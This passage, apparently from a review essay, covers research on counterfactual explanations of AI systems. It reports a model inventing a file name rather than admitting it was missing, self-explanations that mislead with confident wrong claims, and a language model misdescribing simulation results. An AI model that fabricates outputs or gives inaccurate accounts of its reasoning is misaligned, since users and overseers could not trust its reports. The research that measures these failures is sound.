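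The guarantee is an average over similar questions, and it doesn't identify for the operator which report in the set is acceptable. It also requires known answers, which a real network can't supply because nobody can run the same evening's traffic twice. The test requests differed in the number of users, the traffic, the duration or the scheduling rule, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles the same request in different words.

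### Is there any luck to keep?

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that we don't need to reuse the model's random numbers to find out what it might have written after another prompt. We can run the model on that prompt, and each new sample is a counterfactual.

Beckers starts from the fact that computers calculate random numbers from a starting value, which may come from the clock. Taken literally, this means that what the model would have written after another prompt could depend on the day of the week, which nobody who asks the question has in mind. Developers intend the choice of token to be truly random, so Beckers models it that way. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, the model draws from new distributions, and he proves that the original output then carries no information about the new one.

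The two views can give very different probabilities for the same answer. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally likely after either prompt, and the model gave one of them. Replaying the noise gives that answer again with certainty, while a new sample gives it one time in 1,000. Beckers accepts that replay's tendency to keep the output close to the original is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer samples. This tendency is a drawback for counterfactual explanations, which need a very different output.

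This argument seems right for the model's choice of words. A developer who suspects that one sentence in a prompt causes a harmful action needs to know how often the action occurs with and without that sentence. But the argument doesn't extend to the agent's surroundings. The network traffic that evening was a fact, even though nobody had recorded all of it. Beckers also notes that his result doesn't apply to Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. If an imagined run passes through a state and action that really occurred, what followed them in the real run still counts as evidence.

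For a language-model agent, it may be best to sample the text again but keep the environment's conditions the same. Farzaneh and colleagues compared keeping both with keeping neither, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

### Checking a model's own claims

A user can also ask the model itself what would have changed its answer, and test the claim by making the change. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), researchers asked a model to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25. When they gave it the rewritten problem, it answered 26. They also found that leaving the original answer and the request in the conversation strongly affected the new answer, so a fair check needs a fresh conversation.

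A claim that passes this check can still be of little use. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple decisions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They tested each model on every possible combination of attributes, so they knew where its answers changed. When they asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on the income data, but most changed the attributes much more than necessary. When asked what would raise a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house allowed in 46% of cases.

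When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%, because the models changed too little. In the delivery robot example, this is like being told first that the robot would cross a bridge with no ice, which is true but uninformative, and then that it would cross if the chance of a slip were 0.29, which is false. The useful answer is just under 0.17. For one model, 91% of the unsuccessful changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so inconsistent answers don't explain the failures.

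Larger models do better at a looser version of the task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the model to identify the key evidence first made the edits smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but fewer edits changed the classification. These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, since replacing "terrible" with "great" can take a review far past the point where the classification changes.

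Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated investigator looks for odd responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model invented a file name for a software tool because of a rule in its instructions to respond with no other text. When the rule was removed, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The edited prompt is a counterfactual state in the ordinary sense, and the investigator found it by experiment.

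The researchers then asked models whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Training on the results of earlier edits made two models much better at this, including on prompts from a new source. But the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw the same transcript and nothing else. When two smaller models were trained on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of its own behaviour. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, and some explanations misled strong predictors with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

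Other work is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations helped a second model predict the first models' answers to related questions, and concludes that the explanations contain inside knowledge. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on explanations of its original behaviour and reports that its predictions then fit its present behaviour better than its original behaviour. This would not happen if the model had only memorised its answers.

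The dispute over inside knowledge matters less if someone can make the edit and run the model several times. This is easy for a chat reply, and most of this evidence comes from chat or simple classification. Only about 9% of the prompts in Karvonen and colleagues' main source came from agents carrying out tasks. Repeating a decision is harder when an agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment, because researchers first need a safe copy of the agent's environment.

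### A language model as interpreter

A language model can also explain a conventional reinforcement-learning agent. The evidence comes from simulating that agent, so the language model needs no knowledge of itself. In TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues built for the four water tanks, language models select the explanation method, write and check any code, and describe the result.

When a user asks for more conservative or more aggressive control, the system adjusts each pump voltage by the rule

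new voltage = previous new voltage + α (agent's choice − previous new voltage)

If the pump is at 4 volts and the agent would choose 6, "more conservative" with α at 0.3 gives 4.6, and "more aggressive" with α at 1.3 gives 6.6.

GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time with worked examples in its instructions and 96.6% without them. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model tested, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests about behaviour, such as "keep the same action", that fit more than one category, so some of them may have been harmless.

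Writing a new policy caused more serious failures. Some programs crashed, and without a model to diagnose the errors, the system often repeated the same mistake until it ran out of its ten attempts. Other programs ran but didn't do what the user asked. For example, one failed to set the second pump to 1.5 volts whenever the fourth tank rose above a certain level, an error the checking model caught. The system accepts only simple rules and returns an error if the user asks for a standard industrial controller such as PID.

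The description can also be wrong when the simulation is right. One user question was whether doing the opposite of the agent's actions would stop the level in the first tank from initially moving the wrong way. In Kim and colleagues' reading of the simulation, the opposite actions did stop this, but made the same problem worse in the second tank. The language model's answer, printed in their appendix, was that the opposite actions made the problem worse and destabilised both tanks. Kim and colleagues note that the wording can vary between runs while the simulation results are reproducible, so an operator should check the plots before relying on the text.
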